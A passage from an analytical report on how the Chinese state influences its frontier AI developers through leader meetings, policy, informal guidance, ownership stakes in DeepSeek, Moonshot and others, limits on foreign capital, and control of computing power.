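| Spring 2026 | Li Qiang | Moonshot | China Merchants Port, two economists |
| 13 July 2026 | Li Qiang | None | Oil company Sinopec, retailer Pangdonglai, computer maker Sugon |

Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China’s Premier* and Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Premier Li Qiang urges faster adoption of industrial AI* are the sources for the two meetings in the first half of 2026. The spring meeting is probably the one on 10 April reported in Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs meeting on economic situation* (2026). ifeng's *重要节点，总理主持召开经济形势专家和企业家座谈会，8人现场发言* (2026) lists all eight speakers at the July meeting and their employers.

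The premier has heard from three model startups at these meetings, each of them once. If Beijing had settled on one developer, it would probably have invited that company's founder repeatedly. The pattern fits a government that wants to hear from whichever startups are doing well. It could also mean very little, because organisers try to represent many parts of the economy. For example, at the January meeting, both MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, and the badminton player could comment on drafts of the annual government work report and the new Five-Year Plan.

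Investors take invitations seriously. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, was absent from Xi's meeting, and the company's shares fell 7 percent, erasing $2.4 billion of market value, according to Caixin Global (2025). By choosing whom to invite, the state can therefore make it harder or easier for a company to raise money, without spending anything itself. Baidu could absorb the loss and kept training models, but a startup in the middle of a funding round might not be able to absorb a similar one.

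RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, takes Liang's presence at the February meeting as proof that AI is central to China's national strategy, which is probably right. But his presence doesn't show that the leadership preferred DeepSeek to its rivals, because five other developers were also represented there.

Leaders have also praised the industry more than individual firms. At a conference in Dalian in June 2026, Premier Li Qiang said that "multiple" Chinese language models had achieved breakthroughs, according to Xinhua's *China's AI sector sees "explosive growth"* (2026). He added that daily use of Chinese models had passed 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In July, Xi opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in person. South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping says ‘one country’ cannot monopolise AI* (2026) treats his appearance as a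 sign of how important AI has become to China's geopolitical strategy.

### Government purchases and seats on standards bodies

A government contract could help a developer more than a handshake, because it brings revenue. But there is little evidence on government purchases from model developers. Stefanie Kam, writing for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, says a stock market listing can help a company sell to the government. Kam also describes AI startups that sell local governments tools for managing traffic, analysing surveillance footage and automating office work. These purchases are unlikely to put one developer far ahead of the rest, because many cities make them separately and a company can supply such tools without training a frontier model.

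Firms that help write standards learn of new requirements early and have some influence over them. The platform companies named to the national team in 2017 gained this role with the title, since they largely set the interfaces that smaller firms used. Firms no longer need the title to take part. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which have never been on the team, helped draft the safety standard for generative AI.

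### AI Plus and the 15th Five-Year Plan

On 26 August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, published AI Plus, its main policy for spreading AI through the economy. CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025) gives an English translation. The policy covers six fields, including industry, consumption and public governance. It aims for more than 70 percent of the market to use smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. These adoption targets don't name any developers or specify how many China should have.

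The policy's passages on companies also focus on the use of AI. They call for more providers of AI applications and for "Model as a Service", in which customers rent access to a model, according to gov.cn's *AI Industry Poised for Significant Growth!* (2025). The policy encourages open-source development, which tends to help smaller developers because they can learn from published models. It also gives a role to both state and private capital, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*. These measures are compatible with having either a few frontier developers or many.

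The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, focuses more on research. In the translation on the website of WKO, the Austrian chamber of commerce, the plan promises to improve the "new whole-of-nation system", the Chinese term for mobilising the state, companies and universities behind a technical goal. It reserves "unconventional measures" for a list that includes chips, machine tools and basic software. Its AI research programme calls for better chips, new model architectures and work on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its answers). Neither the list nor the research programme names a company or sets a number of developers.

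The plan endorses "race-track" selection for major research tasks. Under this method, the state supports several teams working on the same problem and keeps backing those that do best, which can leave a single winner. If officials applied it to frontier models, today's variety would not rule out a later decision to concentrate support.

Chinese plans seldom name private companies, so these omissions don't rule out a confidential list of favourites. But they do allow a ministry or city to cite national policy when defending its support for a new model developer, which a published limit on the number of developers would have prevented.

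### How informal guidance works

Officials often steer companies by privately telling managers what they would like the company to do, without publishing a rule. This practice is known in China as "window guidance". Its reported subjects include foreign investment, purchases of Nvidia chips and, in summer 2026, foreign access to the most advanced models.

Which officials make these requests is poorly documented. It probably depends on the subject, because an agency's request carries most weight where the agency already has formal powers. The CAC, for example, has power over product launches, and a manager will think of that power even if the official doesn't mention it.

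Requests can also pass through organisations that include both companies and officials. According to CSET, the state uses industry alliances to align companies, universities and local governments with its priorities. CSET cites a count of 190 such alliances in AI in 2019, twice as many as in 2017. Companies can also push back in private, as Baidu did over the 2023 draft rules for generative AI.

Suppose an official asks a startup to turn down a foreign investor. Agreeing means losing one source of money. The startup could legally refuse, but its next filing might then take ten months instead of three. It could never prove that the refusal caused the delay, and it would have no written order to challenge. Refusing would be unwise even if retaliation were fairly unlikely.

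Managers also know what happened to Ant Group, a financial affiliate of Alibaba. Gordon recounts that officials stopped its stock market listing in 2020, and that Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, then largely stayed out of public view. After that example, few companies need to be threatened before they comply. A company may also agree because a request suits it, or because the request is minor and it hopes for help later.

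The state's leverage differs between companies. Geopolitechs reports that MiniMax earns more than 70 percent of its revenue abroad, so a delay in China would threaten a smaller share of its income than for a developer that sells mainly at home. But MiniMax's founder and many of its staff live in China, and like other developers, the company needs computing power and good relations with regulators.

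Outsiders usually learn of such guidance when an employee or investor talks to a reporter. Occasionally a company reveals it by doing something that makes little commercial sense, such as dropping a supplier whose products it prefers. Both kinds of evidence can mislead. A manager may describe a mild suggestion as an order, or blame officials for a decision the company wanted to make anyway. Companies that comply quietly may never attract attention, so the known cases probably overrepresent requests that somebody disliked.

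The effect of guidance on the number of lineages depends on what officials ask for. If they ask every developer to avoid the same foreign chip, costs rise for all of them, and the weakest may drop out. If they ask a cloud company to serve one developer first, that developer's rivals fall behind. An instruction to merge two research teams would remove a lineage directly. None of the three reported subjects is an order to merge or stop training, but all of them can make it more expensive to stay near the frontier.

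### State laboratories and telecom companies

The state could also build a leading model itself, and a few years ago its laboratories were among the strongest developers in China. In 2021, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. That same year, Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen presented PanGu-α, one of the first very large Chinese language models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory later developed the InternLM family.

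State telecom companies also train models, including China Telecom's TeleChat family and China Mobile's Jiutian. Both companies have filed models with the CAC, but the filings give little indication of how capable the models are.

None of these organisations now appears to be near the frontier. In November 2026, Gul named 15 Chinese companies that build their own models, none of them a state telecom operator. That survey covered companies, so the laboratories' absence from it is weaker evidence. MERICS credits academic and state-backed laboratories mainly with producing much of China's top AI talent and many of its startups. Z.ai, which came out of Tsinghua University, is the clearest example of a university team that became a frontier developer by leaving the public sector.

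This movement of people is the main obstacle to a single state project built around a laboratory. The state could give the Shanghai AI Laboratory more chips and money fairly quickly. Assembling a team with recent experience of training frontier models would be harder, because most people with that experience work for private developers that can offer shares and high pay. The telecom companies have data centres, customers and plenty of cash, but they also lack experienced staff.

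Officials could order private developers to lend their best researchers to a laboratory. That might produce one strong state model, but it would weaken several existing lineages, and the new team would need time to learn to work together. Building the project around a successful private developer would be faster. DeepSeek would be an obvious candidate, since the state already owns part of it. Such a project would reduce the number of lineages only if the state also took chips or staff from the other developers.

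The Five-Year Plan allows either approach. It includes national laboratories, universities and leading technology companies among the country's "strategic science and technology forces", without putting the laboratories in charge. A better sign of a state project would be senior researchers moving steadily from companies such as Moonshot and ByteDance to one public institution.

### Do startups become champions through state favour?

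In the February 2026 RSIS essay, Kam argues that Beijing increasingly treats AI startups as national champions. They are supposed to turn China's manufacturing strength into higher productivity and make the country less dependent on foreign technology. Kam considers any single breakthrough less important than whether the startups can together supply chips, cloud services, robots and common standards.

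Kam's evidence includes a series of stock market listings. The chip startup Biren had just begun trading in Hong Kong, and Enflame, which also designs AI chips, had filed to list in Shanghai. Kam writes that listings signal official as well as investor confidence and help companies win large customers. National plans also present AI startups as a way to raise productivity in factories and public services.

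This describes the chip industry well but is less convincing for frontier models. Most of the companies Kam uses as examples make chips, robots or image-recognition software. Kam mentions DeepSeek mainly as a cheap model that other startups can build services on. MERICS found that the Chinese state gave its heaviest support to chipmakers and much less direct support to model developers. Chip factories need enormous investment before they sell anything, while a small team with rented computing power could still build a competitive language model.

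The order of known events also suggests that official favour follows success. Liang met Xi in February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1. Yan spoke at the premier's meeting ten days after MiniMax listed its shares in Hong Kong. When Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, got the same opportunity that spring, the company had recently raised at least $700 million, and its Kimi K2.5 ranked among the world's strongest open models.

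Xiaomi was already a major maker of phones and electric cars when its chief executive, Lei Jun, spoke at Xi's meeting in February 2025. That probably explains the invitation better than its MiMo models, which became popular only later, so Xiaomi does not seem to be an exception. According to Gul, within a year of their release the models accounted for almost a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many different models. Xiaomi could pay for MiMo from its existing business.

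State favour can help a company even after it has succeeded. An invitation from officials may reassure investors and customers, and the extra money then helps the company train its next model. One of two startups with equally good models could get ahead this way, even if officials only meant to congratulate it. The effect is hard to measure because the favoured company was usually doing well already.

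A clearer test would be whether the state kept supporting a developer after its models had fallen behind. Huawei's chip business is a close case, since Beijing has strategic reasons to support the company even while its products trail Nvidia's. Among model developers, by contrast, Baidu was one of the first members of the national team, but its head, Robin Li, did not get a seat at Xi's meeting in 2025.

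## State money and ownership in model developers

State investors own shares in at least four of China's five leading AI startups: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and StepFun. Most of the stakes are small, and some state investors have funded companies that compete with each other. Ownership is easier to check than private instructions, because Chinese companies must register their shareholders. The register seldom gives the terms of an investment, so most of what follows on voting rights and conditions comes from unnamed sources.

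### Where the state's money comes from

Most central government money for AI companies passes through two funds. The Ministry of Finance and the large state banks are the main investors in the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, which invests in chipmakers. Its third phase, set up in 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan (about $50 billion). In January 2025 it financed a new fund for AI companies, the National AI Industry Investment Fund, with about 60 billion yuan. Registered capital is what investors have promised to pay in, so either fund may have much less cash.

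Other parts of the state invest separately. Beijing has its own AI fund, and Shanghai invests through state companies such as Guosheng Group. The telecom operator China Mobile buys shares in startups directly, while the national pension fund invests in them through private funds. These investors have different goals. A pension fund needs returns, a telecom operator may want a good model for its cloud customers, and a city wants the company to stay in the city.

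The largest backer in DeepSeek's first outside funding round was its founder, Liang Wenfeng, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). The state shareholder that joined the register in July was the AI fund. In May 2026, *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026) had cited media reports that the state's chip fund was in talks to lead the round, but it did not. The similarity between the two funds caused confusion. The reports were close, since the chip fund's third phase finances the AI fund, but mixing up the two could make the state's investment seem far larger than it was. Several large state banks also hold indirect stakes in DeepSeek through a third state fund, the National Green Development Fund, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026).

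### DeepSeek's first outside round

For its first three years, DeepSeek took no outside money and relied on Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer. 动察Beating's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026) attributes its later decision to raise outside money to the loss of researchers. The technical report for DeepSeek's V4 model, published in April 2026, marked ten of almost 300 authors as having left. Prominent researchers had gone to Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi, which all train competing models. DeepSeek's staff held share options, but without outside investors the options had no market price and did little to keep staff from accepting large cash offers. A funding round would give the options a market price. If this account is right, DeepSeek sought outside investors because of competition from other Chinese developers, rather than because officials wanted a stake.

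The round closed in June 2026 and raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion. Liang reportedly contributed about 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation*, the commercial investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages. They got no votes and cannot sell for five years. The AI fund was the only exception, buying its shares directly and keeping its voting rights.

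At first, outsiders could only calculate an upper limit on the state's stake. Of the 50 billion yuan in the early reports, Liang, Tencent and CATL had provided 35 billion. That left 15 billion for the AI fund and everyone else, or roughly 4 percent of a company worth 350 to 400 billion yuan. In July, 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reported that the fund's stake in the register was only 0.28 percent. The partnership held 8.52 percent.

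The filed stake fits press reports that the AI fund invested about 1 billion yuan. If 1 billion yuan buys 0.28 percent, the company is worth about 357 billion yuan, close to the reported valuation. Liang's 20 billion yuan is harder to confirm. The partnership and the AI fund hold all the new shares, and outside investors account for almost all of the partnership, which leaves almost no new shares for Liang. He may have added the money without taking new shares, but the evidence for the amount still comes from anonymous sources.

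### What a small voting stake can do

The AI fund owns 0.28 percent of DeepSeek, so it cannot outvote Liang. *Built and Owned*, a 2026 study by WireScreen, which traces Chinese corporate ownership, put Liang's economic interest at 81.6 percent in August and found that Liang also had voting control after the June round. China's Company Law requires two thirds of the votes to approve a merger of a limited company, so the fund can neither force a merger nor block one.

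Like any shareholder in a Chinese limited company, the fund can still read the minutes of shareholder meetings and the financial reports, and ask to inspect the accounts. This could be useful at DeepSeek, which tells investors very little. But the CAC already receives details of a developer's training data and methods through the filing procedure, so the state would mostly learn about the company's finances through the fund.

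A small stake can give an investor much more power if it comes with special rights. In 2021, a company linked to the CAC bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint a director. Neither The Decoder nor WireScreen mentions a board seat or a veto for the AI fund at DeepSeek. Such a right could be in a private shareholder agreement, which would not appear in the public register.

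The exception for the state fund may result from the fund's investment rules rather than from a demand for control. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026), citing an unnamed source, reports that at least one state investor stayed out of the second round because its rules did not let it invest through a structure like Liang's partnership. If the AI fund has a similar rule, it had to buy shares directly, and the votes came with them.

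An official who wanted DeepSeek to delay a release or turn down a customer would not need shares, because the agencies that control filings, exports and investment can put far more pressure on the company. The stake probably matters more to other investors. Graylin thinks DeepSeek's valuation rests partly on the expectation of state support, and having a national fund as a shareholder makes that expectation more believable. The stake cost the fund less than 2 percent of its registered capital.

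### The second round

DeepSeek started talks to raise more money within weeks of the June deal. It first sought at least 10 billion yuan, then suspended the round in July. Liang was frustrated by online reports of remarks made to investors about Chinese AI's dependence on Nvidia chips, according to unnamed sources in Fan and Li's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (2026). By August the company was negotiating again, now for 50 billion yuan, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly reopens talks on a RMB50 billion second funding round* (2026). The target then rose to 80 billion yuan and later to about 100 billion, according to China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026).

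DeepSeek's funding round raised a final total of 105.5 billion yuan, or about $15.8 billion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported details of the round in October, and 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) summarises them in Chinese. State investors provided 27 percent of the money, compared with 2 percent in June.

The table gives the main investors' contributions in billions of yuan. The June figures come from press reports. The October figures combine press reports with calculations from the investors' registered shares.

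| Investor | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | None reported |
| Tencent | 10 | 10 |
| CATL, with related investors | 5 | 10 |
| Monolith (venture capital) | 3 | 7.5 |
| IDG Capital (venture capital) | 3 | 3.5 |
| NetEase (games) | 3 | 2.5 |
| JD.com (online retail) | 3 | None reported |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 1 | 1 |
| China Mobile (state) | – | 8 |
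| CITIC Securities (state) | – | 8 |
| China Life (state) | – | 5 |
| China Telecom (state) | – | 3 |
| All investors | 51 | 105.5 |

The round's November registration supports the reported state share. 杨 lists each investor's percentage contribution to the new partnership. China Mobile, CITIC Securities, China Telecom, and investors linked to China Life and the investment bank CICC account for almost 25 percent. A fund linked to SMIC, the partly state-owned chipmaker, contributed another 1.6 percent. Including the AI fund's billion, which is not in the partnership, the total is about 27 percent of the round.

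The register also helps show how the AI fund invested. Tencent's 10 billion yuan gave it 9.57 percent of the partnership, so the partnership must have raised about 104.5 billion. That is 1 billion less than the reported total for the round, and the AI fund reportedly contributed 1 billion. The fund therefore seems to have bought shares directly again. If it did, its stake is now about 0.4 percent.

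The other state investors accepted the same arrangement as Tencent. They belong to a partnership run by a company that is 99 percent owned by Liang. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that the partnership holds 17.3 percent of DeepSeek and puts DeepSeek's valuation at 615.5 billion yuan. Based on these figures, state investors from both rounds now hold an economic interest of about 5 percent, but only the AI fund's 0.4 percent appears to carry votes outside Liang's control. Tencent alone owns about 4 percent.

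动察Beating reports that Liang still has more than 75 percent. Subtracting the shares sold to outsiders in both rounds leaves almost exactly that much, so the figure probably includes staff-owned shares. By WireScreen's narrower measure, his stake would have fallen from 81.6 percent to about 67 percent. Liang keeps control by either measure.

The rise in the state's share from 2 to 27 percent is the best evidence that the state is moving closer to DeepSeek. But the company seems to have had more bargaining power than its investors, which suggests that the government was not taking it over. Unnamed sources told 杨 that DeepSeek vetted would-be investors, rejected at least one that several fund managers wanted to bring in, and refused almost all requests for better terms. 动察Beating reports that before the June round, a state-backed fund with 3 billion yuan to invest tried to reach High-Flyer's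 managers and got only a company email address.

Some of the state investors also had ordinary commercial reasons to invest. CITIC Securities is reportedly preparing DeepSeek's stock market listing, and banks often invest in companies they expect to take public. China Mobile is a large cloud provider and could sell DeepSeek computing services. Many investors told 杨 that they also wanted to support Chinese AI, though an investor might say this with or without encouragement from an official.

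DeepSeek's fundraising could reduce the number of frontier developers, whoever provided the money. The company raised almost 157 billion yuan in half a year. Its second round alone nearly equaled MiniMax's market value in June, which Jiang gives as $17.7 billion. If training costs keep rising, DeepSeek can afford experiments that smaller rivals cannot. But state investors supplied only about 19 percent of the total, and private investors would probably have bought those shares if the state had stayed out, since demand exceeded supply.

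DeepSeek has not published the terms of the second round, but its planned Shanghai listing may reveal more than the register does, because a prospectus would have to disclose any special voting rights. The company plans to begin the listing process by the end of 2026 and could list in 2027. It will need approval from the Shanghai exchange and the securities regulator, and this will give the state more influence over DeepSeek for several months than a 5 percent economic interest does.

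### State stakes in Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun

The state's largest known stake in a leading AI startup is in Moonshot. The table shows WireScreen's ownership figures for the five companies on 6 August 2026, before DeepSeek's second round. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai cover the listed groups, and the rest cover the Chinese operating companies.

| Developer | Founders' position | Government bodies | Technology companies among the investors |
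|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng: 81.6% | 0.28% | Tencent, JD.com, NetEase |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin: 51.8% | 18.1% | Tencent, Alibaba |
| Z.ai | Eight shareholders acting together: 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% for Tsinghua University | Tencent, Ant Group, Meituan |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie: 22.7% of shares, with extra votes | No figure | Alibaba (12.6%), Tencent |
| StepFun | New register pending | Several state investors; shares unknown | Tencent |

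None of Moonshot's thirteen direct shareholders is a government body. WireScreen found the state's indirect share by tracing each investment fund back to its investors. If a city owns 20 percent of a fund and the fund owns 10 percent of a startup, the city indirectly owns 2 percent of the startup. By this method, 18 government bodies together held 18.1 percent of Moonshot. The national pension fund held 7.4 percent, Shenzhen's finance bureau 2.7 percent, and SASAC, the central state-asset regulator, 1.3 percent.

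These indirect shares give the state much less influence than a direct stake of the same size. An investor in a private fund normally lets the fund's managers choose companies and vote the shares. The pension fund may not have known that its money would go to Moonshot. The 18 bodies belong to different levels of government and have no obvious way to act together. The figure also leaves out Moonshot's overseas holding company, in which other investors may own shares.

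More deliberate state investment followed in spring 2026. Cheng reports that Moonshot had added the Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund, a fund under Shanghai's Guosheng Group, and China Mobile as investors. Cheng describes this as one of the clearest signs that the "national team" was "consolidating around a select group" of AI champions. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Cheng that China Mobile could give Moonshot hundreds of millions of users and a steadier supply of computing power. Those would help Moonshot much more than the money, though Wang was describing a possibility, not a signed contract.

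The evidence suggests that the state is backing a "select group" of developers more than it is "consolidating" them. Meituan's venture arm, not a state fund, led the Moonshot round. Five months later, China Mobile also invested 8 billion yuan in DeepSeek, one of Moonshot's closest rivals, while training its own Jiutian models. An investor that wanted one developer to beat the others would not usually fund two of them. Shanghai state investors, China Life and Pudong Venture Capital had also joined StepFun's round in January. The state has money in most of the leading startups, which gives it some interest in keeping all of them in business.

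Z.ai's state shareholders are easier to identify because its prospectus lists them. Tsinghua University holds 3.5 percent because the company began in one of its departments. At MiniMax, shares with extra votes gave founder Yan Junjie's group 72.1 percent of the voting power when the company listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. A state investor could therefore buy many MiniMax shares on the market without gaining control over its research.

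State ownership does not explain which startups reached the frontier. DeepSeek became famous without any outside investors, and MiniMax did so without a known government stake. Most of these companies received state money after private investors had already shown that the business was worth backing.

### Tencent and Alibaba own parts of their rivals

Tencent has invested in all five startups, and Alibaba in three of them. Both companies train their own frontier models, so they are helping to finance competitors. Meituan, another of the twelve main developers, has invested in Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. WireScreen found that the venture capital firm HongShan, formerly the Chinese arm of Sequoia Capital, was a shareholder in four of the five.

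Tencent's investments in model startups are a hedge against its own Hunyuan models falling behind. If they do, Tencent still profits from whichever startup does best, and it may get good terms for using that startup's models in WeChat. The investments have probably increased the number of model lineages so far, because Tencent could fund each startup without having to decide which one would win.

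Shared owners could also make mergers easier later. An investor with stakes in two struggling startups saves money if they combine and train one model instead of two. Officials who wanted fewer developers could start by talking to Tencent and Alibaba, which have many other businesses to protect. But neither could force a merger alone. Tencent has no votes at DeepSeek, and Alibaba's 12.6 percent of MiniMax gives it little power against Yan's special shares. At Moonshot, Yang Zhilin owns more than half of the Chinese company. Reports of Alibaba's stake in Moonshot range from around 15 to 36 percent.

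### Why cities keep their own firms alive

City governments have a stronger reason than Tencent to oppose mergers, because superiors assess local officials partly on jobs, tax revenue, innovation and stability. If Moonshot took over StepFun and moved its research to Beijing, the country might save money on training, but Shanghai would lose one of its best-known AI companies.

The central government would therefore have to overcome local resistance if it wanted to reduce the number of developers. Shanghai could offer StepFun cheap offices, computing vouchers or another investment from a city fund, and Beijing's city government could do the same for Moonshot. Each city would be acting sensibly from its own point of view, even if together they kept more companies in business than the market would.

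Cities sometimes invest in model developers based elsewhere. Shanghai's Guosheng fund bought a stake in Moonshot, a Beijing company, and Shenzhen and Yangzhou hold indirect stakes in it. Some of these investments are made only for profit. Others may be meant to attract a branch office, which cities often ask for in return for capital.

Local support is also small compared with the cost of staying at the frontier. DeepSeek's second funding round was more than 200 times as large as the 500 million yuan that Shenzhen sets aside each year for computing vouchers. A city can pay a startup's rent and part of its computing bill for years while the startup's models fall further behind, so a count of surviving firms will overstate the number of serious competitors.

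Local officials depend on the Party for their careers, so few would defy a clear order from the top leadership to let a company merge. Competition among the cities matters because the leadership has given no such order and national plans do not set the number of developers.

### Limits on American capital

State investment has become more common, and AI companies now find it harder to accept American money. In April 2026 the NDRC reportedly told them to limit investment from the United States. It has not published a rule, so the exact scope of the limit is unclear, including whether it covers existing shareholders and how a company could get an exception.

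The companies' behaviour is some indirect evidence of pressure. Many Chinese startups used a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which made it easy for foreign venture funds to buy shares. WireScreen reports that StepFun dismantled this structure in April 2026, when regulators were pressing companies to move their ownership back to China, and that Moonshot was considering the same step. Z.ai already had a Chinese parent company. MiniMax, which is listed in Hong Kong, has kept its holding company abroad. A planned listing could also explain StepFun's decision, so the timing alone does not prove that it was following the NDRC's instruction.

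The US Treasury also restricts American investment in some Chinese AI companies, and in October 2026 the United States issued its first fine under its outbound-investment rules, over a Chinese robotics deal, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). Some American funds would therefore have stayed away regardless of the NDRC's position.

The lost capital is unlikely to hurt the strongest developers. The investors named in DeepSeek's two rounds are Chinese companies and funds, and many other investors could not get in. A startup with weaker models may have to turn to Tencent, Alibaba or a city fund if American funds are unavailable and private Chinese investors prefer DeepSeek. The NDRC's instruction would then make such startups more dependent on the state and the big technology companies, even without naming a champion. Hong Kong listings reduce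 this effect, since foreign investors can buy shares in Z.ai and MiniMax there.

### The reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus

The NDRC's order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus, which makes AI agents, is the clearest case of Beijing stopping a foreign company from buying a Chinese AI startup. The founders started Manus in China and later moved its headquarters to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. The move did not stop the NDRC from intervening, and reported limits on the founders' travel made the order harder to ignore.

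This decision was public, unlike the instruction on American capital, but the NDRC gave almost no reasons for it. Other companies had to guess what had made the deal unacceptable. The buyer's nationality, the technology, the move to Singapore and China's separate rules on technology exports could all have mattered. The uncertainty probably discourages more deals than a precise rule would, because founders cannot tell in advance which sales are safe.

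Manus recovered quickly from its split with Meta. Peng reports that it raised more than $500 million in October 2026, its first round since the split. It is reopening its Beijing office, hiring heavily and focusing on personal assistants. Manus had been leaving China and is now rebuilding part of its business there, which is presumably what the NDRC wanted.

The Manus case did not change the number of frontier lineages, because Manus built its agents on other companies' models, but it affects model developers indirectly. When an American startup runs short of money, a larger company can often buy it and keep the team together. Founders of Chinese model developers now have to assume that the NDRC would block an American buyer, which leaves them with a sale to a Chinese company, a stock market listing or a state rescue. In the short run this keeps researchers and their models in China. If several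 developers run out of money at once, the most likely buyers will be Alibaba, Tencent and other companies that already train models, and they would have little reason to keep a second lineage going.

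## State control of computing power and chips

Even well-funded developers need chips, which the state controls more tightly than it controls the companies through its small shareholdings. The NDRC decides which firms may import Nvidia's advanced chips, and officials help divide up the limited output of Chinese chip factories. The state is also linking data centres across the country into a national network. This network gets more publicity than the chip controls but matters less to frontier developers, because scattered data centres cannot do the work of one large training cluster.

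### Who owns and runs the national computing network

"East Data, West Computing", a programme that the NDRC and other agencies launched in 2022, steers new data centres toward regions with cheap land and electricity. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) describes a network of eight hubs, ten data centre clusters and three zones that coordinate computing with power supply. Inner Mongolia sells renewable electricity for about 0.35 yuan ($0.05) per kilowatt-hour, and its climate cools the machines for nearly ten months a year. Twenty of the country's 30 leading private computing companies have set up there, with a combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan. So private companies own many of the machines in the hubs, and the state's role has mainly been to choose the locations.

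The national integrated computing network is supposed to connect these sites so that customers in one region can use spare machines in another. An official action plan on MOFCOM's website, *算力互联互通行动计划*, sets a 2026 deadline for common standards and exchange platforms, and a 2028 deadline for linking most of the country's "public" computing power. The plan includes the public capacity of leading computing companies, so "public" probably means capacity that owners offer to outside customers. A cluster that ByteDance uses only for its own models would then fall outside the network.

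A national service platform already works as a marketplace, with more than 10,000 business users, 200 providers and 2,000 computing products, according to China Daily. The industry ministry, MIIT, can now monitor computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Officials can use this to see where machines are idle, but taking those machines from their owners would be a much bigger step. For now the government describes the network as commercial, and an NDRC spokesperson says in China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026) that market forces will play a decisive role in it.

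The supercomputing internet is a separate project of the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). Its website, which opened in 2024, lets researchers and companies buy computing time from supercomputing centres and commercial providers. Many supercomputers were built for weather models and physics simulations, which need more precise arithmetic than AI does, so training a language model on them is expensive.

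The table compares these three schemes with the cities' computing vouchers.

| Scheme | Who owns the machines | Who schedules the work | Who may use them | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Data, West Computing hubs | Telecom operators, cloud companies, local governments | Each owner | The owner and its customers | Commercial rates, helped by cheap power |
| National integrated computing network | The same owners | Each owner; platforms match orders with spare capacity | Companies and developers | Set by providers |
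| Supercomputing internet | Supercomputing centres and commercial providers | Each centre or provider | Researchers and companies | Set by providers |
| City vouchers | Mostly cloud companies | The cloud company | Eligible local firms | Usually 50 to 80 percent of the normal bill |

Vouchers help small firms much more than frontier developers. Shenzhen divides its annual voucher budget of 500 million yuan among many companies. If it gave the whole budget to one startup to cover half of its computing bill, the startup could rent 1 billion yuan's worth of computing. At an assumed price of 15 yuan per chip per hour, this would pay for about 7,600 advanced chips for a year, fewer than Tencent received in a single batch in summer 2026.

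State ownership of the network may soon increase. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the NDRC is drafting a five-year plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on AI data centres. The centres would form a single grid by 2028, operated mostly by China Mobile and China Telecom. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the core technology, including the chips. These details come from unnamed sources, but a published MIIT plan confirms the general scale, with 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure by the end of 2030.

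If the NDRC adopts the draft, two state companies will rent computing power to a large part of the industry. Both have invested in DeepSeek and train their own models. They could give favoured developers better terms, and outsiders would struggle to tell this apart from an ordinary bulk discount.

### What the official capacity figure counts

China had 2,592 EFLOPS of "intelligent" computing capacity, meaning capacity on chips suited to AI, at the end of September 2026, 146 percent more than a year earlier. 周 and 赵 (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, report the figure from a press conference by an MIIT official. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second, but the official did not specify the number format used in those calculations. If the ministry counts calculations with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, the total equals the rated speed of about 2.6 million Nvidia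 H200 chips. Many chips have twice the rated speed with 8-bit numbers, so the same total could represent half as many of those chips.

The state does not own all this capacity. MIIT collects the data by having companies register their data centres. For the 2024 survey, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization told operators to list every centre with more than 100 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts each (*上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知*, 2025). The notice does not exempt private companies, so the national total probably includes the clusters that Alibaba and Tencent built for themselves.

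Older figures are a poor guide to growth in China's computing power. A government plan that CSET translated set a target of 300 EFLOPS for 2025, of which 35 percent, or 105 EFLOPS, would be intelligent computing. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) cites official data showing 1,590 EFLOPS of intelligent computing at the end of 2025, about fifteen times the target. Companies bought many chips, but officials may also have changed how they count computing power.

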